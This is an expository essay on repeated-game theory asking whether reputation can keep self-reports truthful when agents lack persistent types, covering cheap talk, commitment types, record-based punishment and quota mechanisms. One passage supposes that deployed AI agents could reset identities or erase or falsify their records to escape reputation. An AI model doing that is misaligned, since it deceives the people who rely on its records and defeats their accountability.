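# Can reputation sustain truthful reporting when agents have no persistent types?

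## The question and the concepts it needs

Reputation is what others know or believe about an agent from its past behaviour. Economists treat it as one of the main reasons people keep promises that no court would enforce, because a seller or borrower who cheats may lose the business of everyone who hears about it. The same fear might keep agents honest in their self-reports, which are statements about their own costs, abilities or needs that the listener cannot see. Many theories of reputation assume that each agent has a persistent type, a hidden characteristic that it keeps from one interaction to the next, so that past behaviour is evidence about that type. Whether reputation can keep self-reports truthful without persistent types is a question for the theory of repeated games. It also matters in practice because companies have begun to deploy AI agents that deal with strangers, and many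 of these agents are copies of one model.

### A claim of urgency

Two agents meet, and both want to use a resource that only one can use at a time, such as a priority lane on a road. Each has a task that is either urgent or routine, and only that agent knows which. One tells the other that its task is urgent. If the listener believes this, it gives way, so the speaker gains by saying "urgent" whether or not it is true. In a large population, the two will probably never meet again.

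Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recreated this situation in the laboratory. They put 400 online workers into groups of 20 and paired group members randomly and anonymously in each of 50 rounds. Each member privately learned how many points the resource was worth that round. In half of the groups, the value was 1 or 5 with equal chances; in the other half, it was 9 one time in four and 1 otherwise. If a coin toss decides who gets the resource, a meeting yields 3 points on average in both versions. If the more urgent party always gets it, the average rises to 4 points in the first version and 4.5 in the second. Truthful statements would be enough to secure that gain. But Elokda and colleagues point out that a rule based only on statements would in theory do no better than the coin toss, since every player would always report the highest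 urgency. Their participants instead bid for the resource in an artificial currency called karma, which made claiming urgency costly.

Cheap talk is game theorists' term for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind no one. It fails here even if the listener is well-meaning and wants the more valuable task to go first. Suppose the listener's task is worth 4, and the speaker's is worth 5 if urgent and 1 if routine, with equal chances. Each cell of the table gives the speaker's payoff and then the listener's.

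| Speaker's task | Listener gives way | Listener goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Routine | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |

A listener who knew the truth would give way only to urgent tasks and would earn 4.5 on average. If the listener instead believes whatever the speaker says, a speaker with a routine task gets 1 by calling it urgent and 0 by telling the truth, so it lies. Both kinds of speaker then send the same message, and the listener learns nothing from it. The listener would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3 by giving way and 4 by going first, so it always goes first. The speaker then gets 0, whereas it would average 2.5 if everyone were honest.

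A subtler code would not help. If two messages led the listener to give way with different probabilities, every speaker, urgent or not, would choose the message more likely to make the listener give way. Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, states the general result that every equilibrium is uninformative when the sender always wants the same one of two responses. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

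Cheap talk is unreliable because of conflicting interests, not because it is cheap. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an employer who must give a worker either a demanding or an undemanding job and does not know the worker's ability. If able workers enjoy the demanding job and less able workers find it stressful, the worker has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe what the worker says. If the demanding job pays more and every worker wants it, the employer learns nothing from the same statement. When interests partly coincide, vague messages can still be credible.

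A sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth can sometimes still convey information if there is more than one thing to report on. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller with two goods only wants to make a sale. The seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an agent with two tasks might truthfully say which is more urgent, but it could not credibly say that either is urgent enough for a stranger to give way.

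### Repeated games among strangers

In a single meeting the listener has no way to punish a lie. In a repeated game, players face the same interaction, called the stage game, every period, and each can base its behaviour on what it has seen so far. Each player maximises the sum of its payoffs, with a payoff next period counting δ times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Theorists often require equilibrium strategies to remain optimal after every possible history, including those in which someone has cheated, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

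The usual stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who defect get 0 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g. If everyone sees every action and a single defection permanently ends all cooperation, then cooperation is an equilibrium when g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), meaning that the gain from cheating today does not exceed the discounted value of the cooperation lost. This condition does not depend on the population size, N.

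Monitoring is public if all players observe the same signal of what happened, as when a platform posts every rating, and private if different players observe different things. Under random matching, the population splits into pairs each period, and each player is equally likely to meet any of the N − 1 others. In the basic model, a player sees only what its partner does. Matching is anonymous if players also cannot tell whom they have met.

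Suppose players do recognise each other, but only the victim of a defection retaliates. The cheater meets that victim in one period out of N − 1 on average, so the condition becomes g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)). With δ = 0.99 and 1,000 players, punishment by the victim alone deters gains only up to about 0.1, compared with 99 when everyone punishes. Strangers therefore depend on third parties to punish cheaters, and those third parties need to know whom to punish.

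Lies are harder to detect than defections. A player in the prisoner's dilemma sees at the end of the period whether its partner defected, whereas an agent that gave way to a task reported as urgent may never find out whether it was. Two quantities describe how well a community can tell lies from honest reports. The detection probability q is the chance that someone later discovers a lie and records it, and the false alarm rate e is the chance that an honest report is recorded as a lie.

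### Two meanings of reputation

Economists use the word "reputation" for two quite different mechanisms. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral 2005) distinguishes expecting an agent to do something from believing an agent to be something.

A belief-based reputation is what others believe about an agent's type. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain it with a firm that chooses high or low effort and a succession of customers who will buy a customised product only if they expect high effort. The firm earns 2 per period if it works hard and customers trust it, and 1 if it shirks and they do not. When customers are certain that the firm is an ordinary profit-maximiser, a long run of high effort gives them no reason to expect high effort in future, because the remaining game is the same as the original one. But if they think there is even a small chance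 that the firm is a type that always works hard, each period of unexpected effort raises that probability, until customers begin to trust the firm. A sufficiently patient firm can exploit this, so no equilibrium gives it a payoff near 1. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the general form of this lower bound.

In record-based reputation, others look at an agent's history and treat it well or badly as the equilibrium strategies prescribe, without inferring its type. A defector loses its good standing even though everyone knows it is no different from anyone else. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies this kind of reputation among randomly matched players who have limited records of past play. The weakness of record-based reputation is that it rests on convention. As Mailath and Samuelson note, the link between past behaviour and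 expected behaviour holds in some equilibria of a repeated game and fails in others. In the prisoner's dilemma there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the records and defects.

Belief-based reputation requires a persistent type to learn about, so it cannot arise when agents have none. Record-based reputation still can, but it is not guaranteed to.

### What fails to persist

"No persistent types" can mean that everyone has the same motives and that everyone knows it. This is the standard assumption in repeated-game theory, and customers were certain about the firm above in this sense. The assumption still allows for records of past behavior.

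The phrase "no persistent types" can also mean that agents' private facts do not last. In the model of *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), each user's urgency follows a random process that is independent across users and periods. Each user therefore has fresh private information in every period, and yesterday's urgency does not help predict today's. An agent with fresh information can still have a lasting character. A scrupulous agent may have urgent tasks on some days and routine ones on others, and listeners could still learn that it is scrupulous.

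Changing circumstances also make honesty harder to sustain by changing how tempting it is to cheat. Cabral gives the example of a borrower who can either repay a loan of 1 or keep it. If repaying always leaves a profit of 0.5, the borrower stays honest when δ is at least 0.5. If the profit is instead 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average is the same but the required δ rises to about 0.62, because the borrower must be willing to repay even when the profit is only 0.2.

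Finally, the agent or its name may not last. An agent can escape both kinds of reputation through an identity reset, dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. In Cabral's model of a seller, trust collapses if new names are free, but survives if starting afresh costs more than the effort saved by cheating once, divided by δ. This reading bears most directly on AI agents at present. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the identity and registration systems markets rely on for people and firms do not yet exist for AI agents, which might also be able to erase or falsify their records. Firms may also run many copies of the same agent. Since copies share their weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), it is unclear whether they should have one reputation or many.

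### What agents report on

The claim of urgency is a report on a present private fact. Agents also report on their own past conduct, as when a contractor lists previous jobs, and on the conduct of others, which is gossip in a broad sense that includes online ratings. These three kinds of report differ in who could gain from a lie and what could expose it.

Lying about a present fact is tempting because the speaker benefits at once and evidence against the lie may never appear. Past conduct, however, was witnessed by at least one other agent. Even so, cooperation can break down if agents control their own records. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, analyses anonymous random matching in which players can add signals to their records or remove them, and proves that sufficiently long-lived players will almost never cooperate. This nearly reverses the standard theory,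 in which a longer future makes cooperation easier.

In the model in Ahn and Suominen's *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* (1999), buyers watch some of the trades around them and tell one another whether a seller is "good" or "bad". This can keep all sellers honest even though each buyer sees only a small part of the market. But people often gain little directly from gossip, so they need a reason to speak up, and to speak accurately when the subject can retaliate. According to research described in Wolitzky's survey, eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings in return.

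These reports depend on each other. A community can punish a false claim of urgency only if somebody reports the lie, and that report may itself be false.

### What a positive answer would have to show

For reputation to sustain truthful reporting, the repeated game must at least have an equilibrium in which agents report truthfully even though a lie would benefit them in the current meeting. Several well-known results establish similar equilibria for cooperation, some under surprisingly minimal conditions. These results alone settle little, because many of the equilibria are fragile.

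Contagion, the strategy of defecting against everyone after meeting one defection, is fragile because a single mistake can make cooperation collapse across the whole population. Modified versions tolerate rare mistakes in a population of fixed size, but Wolitzky notes in a survey that this result does not hold for populations that grow while each player's error rate stays the same. The problem is worse for self-reports because honest statements will sometimes look like lies.

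Another is the presence of a few bad types, players who always defect whatever the incentives. They matter even though the question assumes that persistent types are absent, because no one can be sure that every member of a large population is alike, and an arrangement that works only under that certainty is of little use. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that the possibility of bad types makes cooperation impossible in large anonymous groups, under a smoothness condition on the distribution of their number. Letting players recognise one another helps little if the group is large relative to their patience. According to Wolitzky, free communication about other players' standing does help, but this again raises the question of why anyone would gossip truthfully.

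Real agents must also reach the truthful equilibrium. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which listeners ignore all messages and speakers therefore have no reason to make them meaningful. There is little theory on how a large group settles on one equilibrium of a repeated game, and Wolitzky knows of no work on the problem. We therefore need evidence on behaviour, and behaviour can depart from the theory in either direction. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. But participants in the study by Elokda and colleagues overbid when their urgency was low and so gained less than predicted, although 90% of them still did better than they would have under random allocation.

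## Theory: reputation as a belief about a lasting type

The modern theory of belief-based reputation grew out of a puzzle about threats. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and a rival in each town decides, one town after another, whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt both the store and the rival. In the last town the store has no later rival to deter, so it will share the market. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet fighting the first few rivals seems sensible.

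In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the puzzle by assuming that rivals see a slight chance that the store is a commitment type, a player that takes the same action every period whatever its incentives. Here the commitment type always fights. If an ordinary store shared the market with the first rival, it would reveal that it was ordinary, and the others would enter. If it fights, rivals remain uncertain. Mailath and Samuelson note that in these models the ordinary player imitates the commitment type in all but a relatively small number of final periods. Rivals understand this and stay out anyway, because an ordinary store with many towns still ahead of it will fight too.

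For self-reports, the natural commitment type is an agent that always tells the truth.

### How often opponents can be surprised

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) derived the lower bound mentioned earlier from a limit on such surprises. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees the whole record. The argument relies mainly on Bayes' rule.

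Let μ be the probability that opponents currently give to the truthful commitment type, and let π be the probability they give to hearing the truth this period. The second number is at least as large as the first, because an ordinary player may also tell the truth. Since the commitment type is certain to do so, a true report raises μ to μ/π. After n true reports, the probability of the commitment type is

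μ₀ / (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ),

where μ₀ is the prior, the probability at the outset. No probability can exceed 1, so the product of the πs can never fall below μ₀. Now suppose opponents trust a report only if π is above some threshold π\*. Every period of distrust multiplies the product by π\* or less, so the number of such periods is at most

ln μ₀ / ln π\*.

With a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, this is 4.61/0.69, or about 6.6, so opponents can distrust a consistently truthful player at most six times. Each period of distrust at least doubles the probability of the commitment type, so it rises from 0.01 to at least 0.64 after six periods, and a seventh doubling would take it past 1. The limit is the same in every equilibrium, regardless of how patient the player is or which other types opponents consider possible.

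Six bad periods matter little to a patient player. In the earlier example of the customised product, the hard-working firm earns 0 per period until customers trust it and 2 per period afterwards. If gaining their trust takes six periods, the firm's discounted average payoff is 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ is 0.99 but only 1.06 when δ is 0.9, barely more than the 1 it would get by shirking.

This reasoning fails if chance redraws the player's type every period. The chain of multiplications assumes that opponents start each period with the probability they reached at the end of the last one. When types are redrawn, opponents start at 0.01 every time. A true report may still persuade them that the player was probably truthful in that period, but it is no evidence about the next. The number of surprises therefore has no limit, and an ordinary player cannot gradually reduce its opponents' distrust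 by imitating a truthful one.

Even with a fixed type, the reputation argument holds only if opponents can see how the player behaves. Mailath and Samuelson describe a variant in which customers first decide whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. Customers who expect low effort never buy, so a firm that would work hard never gets to show it. The firm can therefore earn nothing in equilibrium, even though customers think it may be a commitment type. Self-reports have the same problem if the truth of a claim comes out only when someone acts on it, because a population that ignored all claims of urgency would never learn who makes them honestly.

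### Reputations for honesty

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) applied the idea to information. In his models, one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the second becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An adviser with hostile motives therefore has a reason to tell the truth for a time. Sobel also describes when such an adviser gains more by lying and losing its reputation. If its credibility is worth 10 in future business, it will pass up a lie that gains 3 but tell one that gains 15, so a long record of honesty about small matters is weak evidence of honesty about a large one.

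A lasting reputation for honesty is possible even when the facts behind an agent's statements change every period. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, study a firm whose cost of producing high quality varies randomly between low and high from period to period. If consumers trust the firm, high quality earns it 1 in a low-cost period and −1 in a high-cost period, while low quality earns it 2 in either. Low quality earns 0 if consumers don't trust the firm. The firm sees its cost, announces the quality it intends to deliver, and then chooses what to deliver. Consumers see the announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. An honest type can announce either quality but always delivers what it announced, whereas an opportunistic type is free to break its word.

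Suppose costs are low in three periods out of four. A firm that relied on a reputation for always delivering high quality would have to deliver it even at a loss, and could earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per period. If consumers believed its announcements, it could promise high quality only when costs were low and earn 0.75.

But in one equilibrium both types always announce and deliver low quality, because consumers would take a promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist. The honest firm keeps its word in every period but earns nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears if each quality level is occasionally the only one available, as when a contractor is ill or an inspection forces a firm to meet the standard. The honest type then makes every announcement from time to time, so consumers can't rule it out after any announcement. The limit on surprises applies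 again, and if such constraints are rare, both types of a patient firm earn close to 0.75 or more in every equilibrium.

The published version, *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei 2022), extends the result to firms that must sometimes break promises they meant to keep, and to consumers who learn of past honesty only through noisy reports. Letting consumers see every past announcement and action does not always help, because an opportunist must then keep its word and also make the kinds of announcements an honest type would make, which may not be the profitable ones.

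The result covers promises better than claims about private facts, because it requires that the listener's payoff not depend on the speaker's private information. A claim of urgency doesn't meet this condition, since the listener wants to give way only if the task is urgent. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an example of this kind in which the short-lived players never trust the long-lived one and never learn anything about its type. They also point out that a private state may be hard to verify afterwards, whereas a broken promise is often easier to see.

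The limit on surprises can also constrain what agents report about others. In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2007) consider a client who repeatedly orders from the same pizza service. A delivered pizza costs 1, a restaurant pizza costs 1.2, and a hot pizza is worth 2 to the client. Prompt delivery costs the service 0.8. If a pizza is late, the service can admit it and refund the client, or keep the money and risk a complaint. A complaint costs the client a fine of 0.01 and the service 2.5 in future business. Clients may accept an occasional cold pizza and report no problem, because delivery is still the better deal overall. As a result, up to 10% of the reports on record can be false.

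Suppose the service thinks some clients always report truthfully. An ordinary client can imitate them by complaining every time. For a client who orders about 20 times, the model's formula implies that the service stops taking the risk once it expects a complaint with probability of about 0.63. If it believes 20% of clients are committed to honesty, it will deliver a late pizza without a refund at most three times to a client who always complains. At 40% the limit is one, and above that level at most 0.5% of reports are false. When the share is below about 25%, the possibility of committed reporters hardly improves on the original 10%. These shares are much larger than the 1% used above. The model also applies only if clients keep returning to the same provider, and strangers do not.

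### When everyone is tempted

All these results rely on a type that is honest whatever its incentives. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) assumes no such type. In its model, every seller gains by betraying a buyer's trust, and sellers differ only in how much they gain. A seller whom a buyer trusts earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort. The cost θ never changes, and only the seller knows it. Buyers see all past outcomes and are willing to trust the seller if they believe the probability of high effort is at least γ.

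If buyers know θ, the seller can earn at most 1 − θ in equilibrium. Buyers trust the seller only in periods when it might work hard, so working hard whenever they trust it must be among its best plans, and that plan never earns more than 1 − θ in a period. If buyers do not know θ, the highest equilibrium payoff of a very patient seller is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. The first factor is what the seller would earn if it could bind itself to work just often enough to keep buyers' trust.

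With γ = 0.5 and possible costs of 0.1 and 0.5, the high-cost seller can earn 0.71 instead of 0.5, while the low-cost seller still gets 0.9. The high-cost seller occasionally shirks and then rebuilds its reputation, and buyers remain unsure whether its cost is high or low. The formula does not depend on how likely the low cost is. As the lowest possible cost approaches zero, every seller can do nearly as well as if it could commit in advance.

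A lasting difference in temptation can therefore replace a commitment type, but Pei's formula gives only the best equilibrium. It does not rule out bad ones, which the approach with commitment types can do in some games. The advantage also depends on each seller's cost staying the same. If sellers drew new costs every period, past effort would be no evidence that a seller's current cost was low.

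### Honest advisers who lie

In the models so far, agents benefit from resembling a good type. They may also want to avoid resembling a bad one, which can make them less honest. Mailath and Samuelson mention a 2001 model of this kind by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser either shares the listener's interests or is biased towards one answer.

Suppose a dispatcher asks an adviser whether a task is urgent. There is a 20% chance that the adviser is biased and always says "urgent". A well-meaning adviser judges correctly 90% of the time and, to begin with, reports honestly. The task then turns out to be urgent. If the adviser said "urgent", the dispatcher's suspicion of bias rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%, even though the answer was correct. If the adviser wrongly said "routine", suspicion falls to zero, because a biased adviser would never have said it.

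A well-meaning adviser may therefore call an urgent task routine to protect its reputation for good intentions, so that the dispatcher will listen on later and more important occasions. Morris showed that if those later occasions matter enough, the adviser's messages convey no information. This distortion cannot arise when agents have no lasting type, because the adviser then has no suspicion about its type to dispel.

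### Reputations that fade and reputations that last

The guarantee that a patient player can profit from imitation applies to its total payoff as seen from the start, and doesn't imply that the reputation lasts. Mailath and Samuelson, with Martin Cripps, proved that if opponents see a player's actions only through noisy signals, they eventually become almost certain that an ordinary player is ordinary.

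The proof is by contradiction. Suppose opponents stayed unsure of the player's type for ever. An endless series of signals would reveal any difference in behaviour between the two types, so opponents could stay unsure only if they expected the ordinary player to act exactly like the commitment type. They would then attribute every bad signal to chance and keep trusting the player. But once the player realises that bad signals won't reduce this trust, it cheats, which contradicts what opponents expected. The result matters for self-reports because evidence about them is usually noisy.

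Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a version of the customised-product game in which high effort produces a good signal two-thirds of the time and low effort one-third of the time. If there is some chance that the firm is a commitment type, a sufficiently patient firm earns at least 1.75 on average in any equilibrium. Yet in some equilibria the firm almost certainly ends up shirking permanently. Its average payoff can still be that high because the shirking starts so late that discounting makes it negligible to the firm, though not to the customers who arrive then.

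Occasional changes of type can sustain a reputation. In the model of Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, a new player sometimes replaces the long-lived one without opponents noticing, much as a company might put a new model version behind an existing name. If a replacement occurs with probability r in each period and is a commitment type with probability μ₀, opponents must always assign a probability of at least rμ₀ to facing a commitment type, however bad the record. Even a tiny lower bound can be enough to sustain a patient player's reputation.

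For the product game with visible effort, their bound guarantees the firm an average payoff of 2(1 − x/ln 2), where

x = (1 − δ) ln(1/μ₀) + ln(1/(1 − r)).

The first term reflects the loss from having to convince customers, which patience reduces, and the second reflects the doubt that replacements keep creating. The guarantee after an arbitrary history uses rμ₀ in place of μ₀. The guarantee is empty if x reaches ln 2. The table uses δ = 0.99 and μ₀ = 0.01.

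| Chance of replacement per period | Guaranteed payoff at the start | Guaranteed payoff after any history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | none |
| 1% | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 100% | none | none |

A 1% chance of replacement leaves the firm only slightly worse off at the start and gives it a payoff guarantee that it can never lose. At 30%, the guarantee adds nothing, because the firm can always earn at least 1 by shirking.

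Replacement also helps when firms work hard to distinguish themselves from incompetent ones. In another model by Mailath and Samuelson, customers pay more the surer they are that a firm is competent. If firms are never replaced, customers eventually become so sure that one bad outcome barely affects their opinion, and the firm stops trying. If an incompetent firm might have taken over unnoticed, each outcome keeps affecting customers' opinion, and constant high effort is an equilibrium as long as the cost of effort is low enough. Short memories can have a similar effect. In a model by Qingmin Liu, customers see only what the firm did in the previous period, and an ordinary firm repeatedly builds up its reputation and exploits it.

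When types change completely every period, the past contains no information about the present type and the guarantee disappears. Good behaviour may still be possible by convention. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium in which a firm works hard until a bad outcome occurs, goes through a fixed number of periods of low effort and low prices, and then works hard again. This is an equilibrium even if everyone knows that the firm is ordinary, provided that effort costs little and all customers see the same outcomes. But conventions cannot always sustain good behaviour. In the noisy game where a possible commitment type guarantees a patient firm at least 1.75, if customers know that the firm is ordinary, the only equilibrium is one in which it shirks in every period and earns 1, however patient it is.

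## Theory: honest reports of fresh private information

Agents who all know that they are alike can still keep one another honest by convention if lies are discovered often enough. A small model gives the minimum rate of discovery.

### The baseline condition

Each period an agent learns a new private fact and reports it to a partner. While others trust its reports, an honest agent earns v per period on average. A lie adds g in the current period. With probability q, someone discovers the lie and records it. If so, everyone ignores the agent's reports from the next period onwards, and it earns nothing.

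Seen from the next period, a future in which others trust the agent is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). A lie forfeits this future with probability q, so honesty is the better choice if

δqv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

We only need to consider one lie at a time. An agent whose lie goes undetected still has a clean record and will draw a new private fact, so it faces the same choice as before.

Suppose that g = 2, v = 1 and δ = 0.9. The future is then worth 9 in today's terms, so q must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The threat therefore works even if more than three in four lies go undiscovered. In the earlier example of the priority lane, a speaker gains only 1 by calling a routine task urgent, and trust is worth 2.5 per period to an agent that is always the speaker, so q needs to be only about 0.04. With the original numbers, delaying the punishment by ten periods raises the required q to 0.64.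 If the gain from lying varies, as it did for Cabral's borrower, g must be the largest gain the agent will ever face.

This calculation does not use beliefs about the agent's type. The agent's reputation depends only on its record, and the punishment is the babbling equilibrium applied to one agent.

Now suppose that an honest report has a probability e of going on record as a lie. Even an honest agent keeps its good standing from one period to the next only with probability 1 − e. The value V of being trusted therefore satisfies V = v + δ(1 − e)V, which gives V = v/(1 − δ(1 − e)). Lying raises the chance of a bad record from e to q, so honesty pays if

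δ(q − e)v/(1 − δ(1 − e)) ≥ g.

With e = 0.05, good standing is worth 6.9 instead of 10, and the required q rises from 0.22 to about 0.37. False alarms do damage in two ways: they narrow the difference between the prospects of liars and honest agents, and they make good standing less valuable because it won't last. Solving the condition for q gives

q ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δv) + e(1 + g/v).

In the example, the condition is q ≥ 0.22 + 3e. Each extra percentage point of false alarms (e) requires three more percentage points of detection (q), and if e is above about 0.26, even certain detection is not enough. Greater patience shrinks the 0.22 towards zero but does not change the 3e term.

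Permanent exclusion may seem harsh, since it befalls an honest agent after 20 periods on average. A ten-period suspension raises the value of good standing from 6.9 to 7.7, but liars also lose less, so q must be at least 0.49. A community with weak detection may therefore need a harsher penalty.

### Rationing claims nobody can check

Some self-reports can never be checked. If nobody can tell afterwards whether a task was urgent, a lie is no more likely than an honest report to be recorded as a lie. Then q equals e, the left side of the condition is zero, and no amount of patience helps. But others can still count how often an agent claims urgency.

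*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) turned this into a general method. It groups many similar decisions and requires each agent to make each possible claim as often as that claim would be true on average. Suppose an agent has 20 tasks, each with an even chance of being urgent, and must label exactly ten of them "urgent". Priority is worth 5 for an urgent task and 1 for a routine one. If the agent has ten urgent tasks, moving a label from an urgent task to a routine one loses it 4, so it does best to label truthfully even though nobody checks the labels.

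The quota itself forces some errors. An agent with twelve urgent tasks must call two of them routine, and one with eight must call two routine tasks urgent. On average, about 1.8 of the 20 labels are wrong, or 9%. With 200 tasks the share falls below 3%, because large samples stay closer to their expected proportions.

The method also works on problems that ordinary contracts can't solve. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a buyer and a seller each privately know which of five possible values an object has to them. For a single sale, no set of rules can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, that both want to take part and that both report truthfully. If they link many such sales and each must report each value in a fifth of them, the share of correct decisions approaches one as the number of sales grows.

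Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that an agent who is as truthful as its quota allows can guarantee itself nearly the intended payoff, whatever the others do. Every equilibrium must therefore give agents roughly that payoff, which rules out the bad equilibria that conventions can have. This guarantee requires a mechanism that acts on the labels automatically, so that listeners cannot decide to ignore them. The theorem also requires that the designer know how likely each private fact is, that the facts be independent, and that each agent's payoff depend only on its own facts.

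Real quotas meet these conditions imperfectly. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate limits on the resulting error. If a doctor must prescribe one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota, at most 10% of patients get the wrong drug on average. If the regulator underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, the error rate for a doctor with many patients is below 2%. It can exceed 1% because of what they call a "cascade of lies". An agent with too few highly urgent tasks to fill its quota could relabel one routine task as highly urgent. It may instead prefer to call a moderately urgent task highly urgent and a routine task moderately urgent, which takes two lies instead of one. No other mechanism without payments can improve on the quota's guarantee.

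Whether quotas work also depends on the agent's preferences. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with enough decisions, quotas can implement a rule only if the agent could not gain by permuting its claims, for instance by swapping "urgent" and "routine". A doctor who is more eager to prescribe painkillers to patients in greater pain will use the quota on them, but one who earns more from patients with mild complaints will use it on those patients instead and still report the expected totals. The same condition determines which rules a designer could implement with payments in a single decision, so a long enough series of reports can substitute for payments.

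The parties need not observe each other's payoffs. Wernerfelt (2025), in *Submitting to Authority*, uses a quota to explain why workers accept a constant hourly wage to follow orders they don't know in advance. The employer and worker need to know only the distributions of costs and values, and the quota lets them identify orders that aren't worth carrying out. When even the distributions are unknown, a planner may have to inspect reports. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies repeated allocation in which the planner can audit reports at a cost.

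### Reports that arrive one at a time

In a repeated game the 20 tasks arrive in sequence, and an agent must label each before it sees the next. Elokda and colleagues say the natural way to play under a quota is to report truthfully until one kind of label runs out, then use the other kind for the remaining tasks. In the example, this produces the same number of wrong labels as before, but they all fall near the end. By then anyone who has kept count knows which label must come next and learns nothing from it.

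A 1994 result by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin shows that sufficiently patient players can come arbitrarily close to full efficiency when their private information is drawn independently each period. The problem is harder when private information, such as a firm's production cost, tends to persist for a while. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows why plain quotas fail in that case and how to repair them.

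Their example is a cartel of two firms, which report their costs each period and let the cheaper one sell at a high fixed price. Suppose firm 1's cost is either 1 or 4, firm 2's is either 2 or 6, and the price is 10. Each cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. If both firms are honest, firm 2 should make the sale a quarter of the time, when its cost is 2 and firm 1's is 4. It then earns (10 − 2)/4 = 2 per period on average.

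Suppose each firm must report each of its two costs half the time. Firm 2 can meet this requirement while ignoring its own cost, by reporting 2 whenever firm 1 reported 4 in the previous period and 6 otherwise. Firm 1 probably still has a cost of 4, so firm 2 makes the sale 45% of the time. Half of these sales come when its true cost is 6, but it still earns 0.45 × 8/2 + 0.45 × 4/2 = 2.7.

Escobar and Toikka therefore group the periods by what both firms reported last time and what the rival reports now, and test within each group whether a firm reports each cost as often as it would if it were honest. If firm 2 reports a low cost too often after a high report from firm 1, it fails the test. The mechanism then replaces its reports with random ones that imitate its cost process. An honest firm almost always passes, whatever its rival does, and faces the same distribution of rival reports as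 it would if both were honest. It can therefore secure nearly its full share of the profits by telling the truth.

The final step removes the mechanism and has the firms run the test themselves, repeating it in long blocks of periods. If one firm quotes a price other than the one the reports call for, its rival charges very low prices for a while and then receives a larger share of sales as compensation. Under mild conditions, sufficiently patient players can approximate any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could get while the others punished it. The proof bounds payoffs without working out the equilibrium strategies, so it guarantees the payoffs of near-honest reporting more directly than it guarantees that each report is honest.

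Escobar and Toikka also observe that the conclusion can fail if private facts never change. In some games with permanent private facts, such as bargaining over a good whose value never varies, equilibrium payoffs stay well below the efficient level however patient the players are. Belief-based reputation depends on permanence, but permanence can discourage honest reports of private facts, because an agent that reveals a permanent fact once has revealed it for all future periods.

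### Paying for a claim with future treatment

A simpler way to make people report urgency honestly is to charge them for claiming it. In the priority lane example, suppose now that the listener cares only about its own task, worth 4. If the speaker must pay the listener 4.5 to go first, only a speaker with an urgent task, worth 5, will pay, and the listener prefers 4.5 to going first.

When agents cannot use money, changes in their future payoffs can replace monetary transfers. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2013) build their equilibria on this idea in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*. After each report, the players adjust the average payoffs they can expect from then on by giving way to one another more or less often. A fee of x today corresponds to a reduction of x(1 − δ)/δ in a player's average payoff from the next period onwards, where δ is the discount factor. For a fee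 of 4.5, the reduction is 0.5 per period if δ is 0.9 and about 0.05 if δ is 0.99. Patient players can therefore replace large fees with small adjustments to future payoffs.

The repeated game then reduces to a standard problem in mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for people with private information. The problem is to find payments that make honest reporting worthwhile in a single decision. Hörner and colleagues replace those payments with changes in future payoffs. When private facts persist for a while, they add a correction for what a player's current state is worth to that player over the coming periods.

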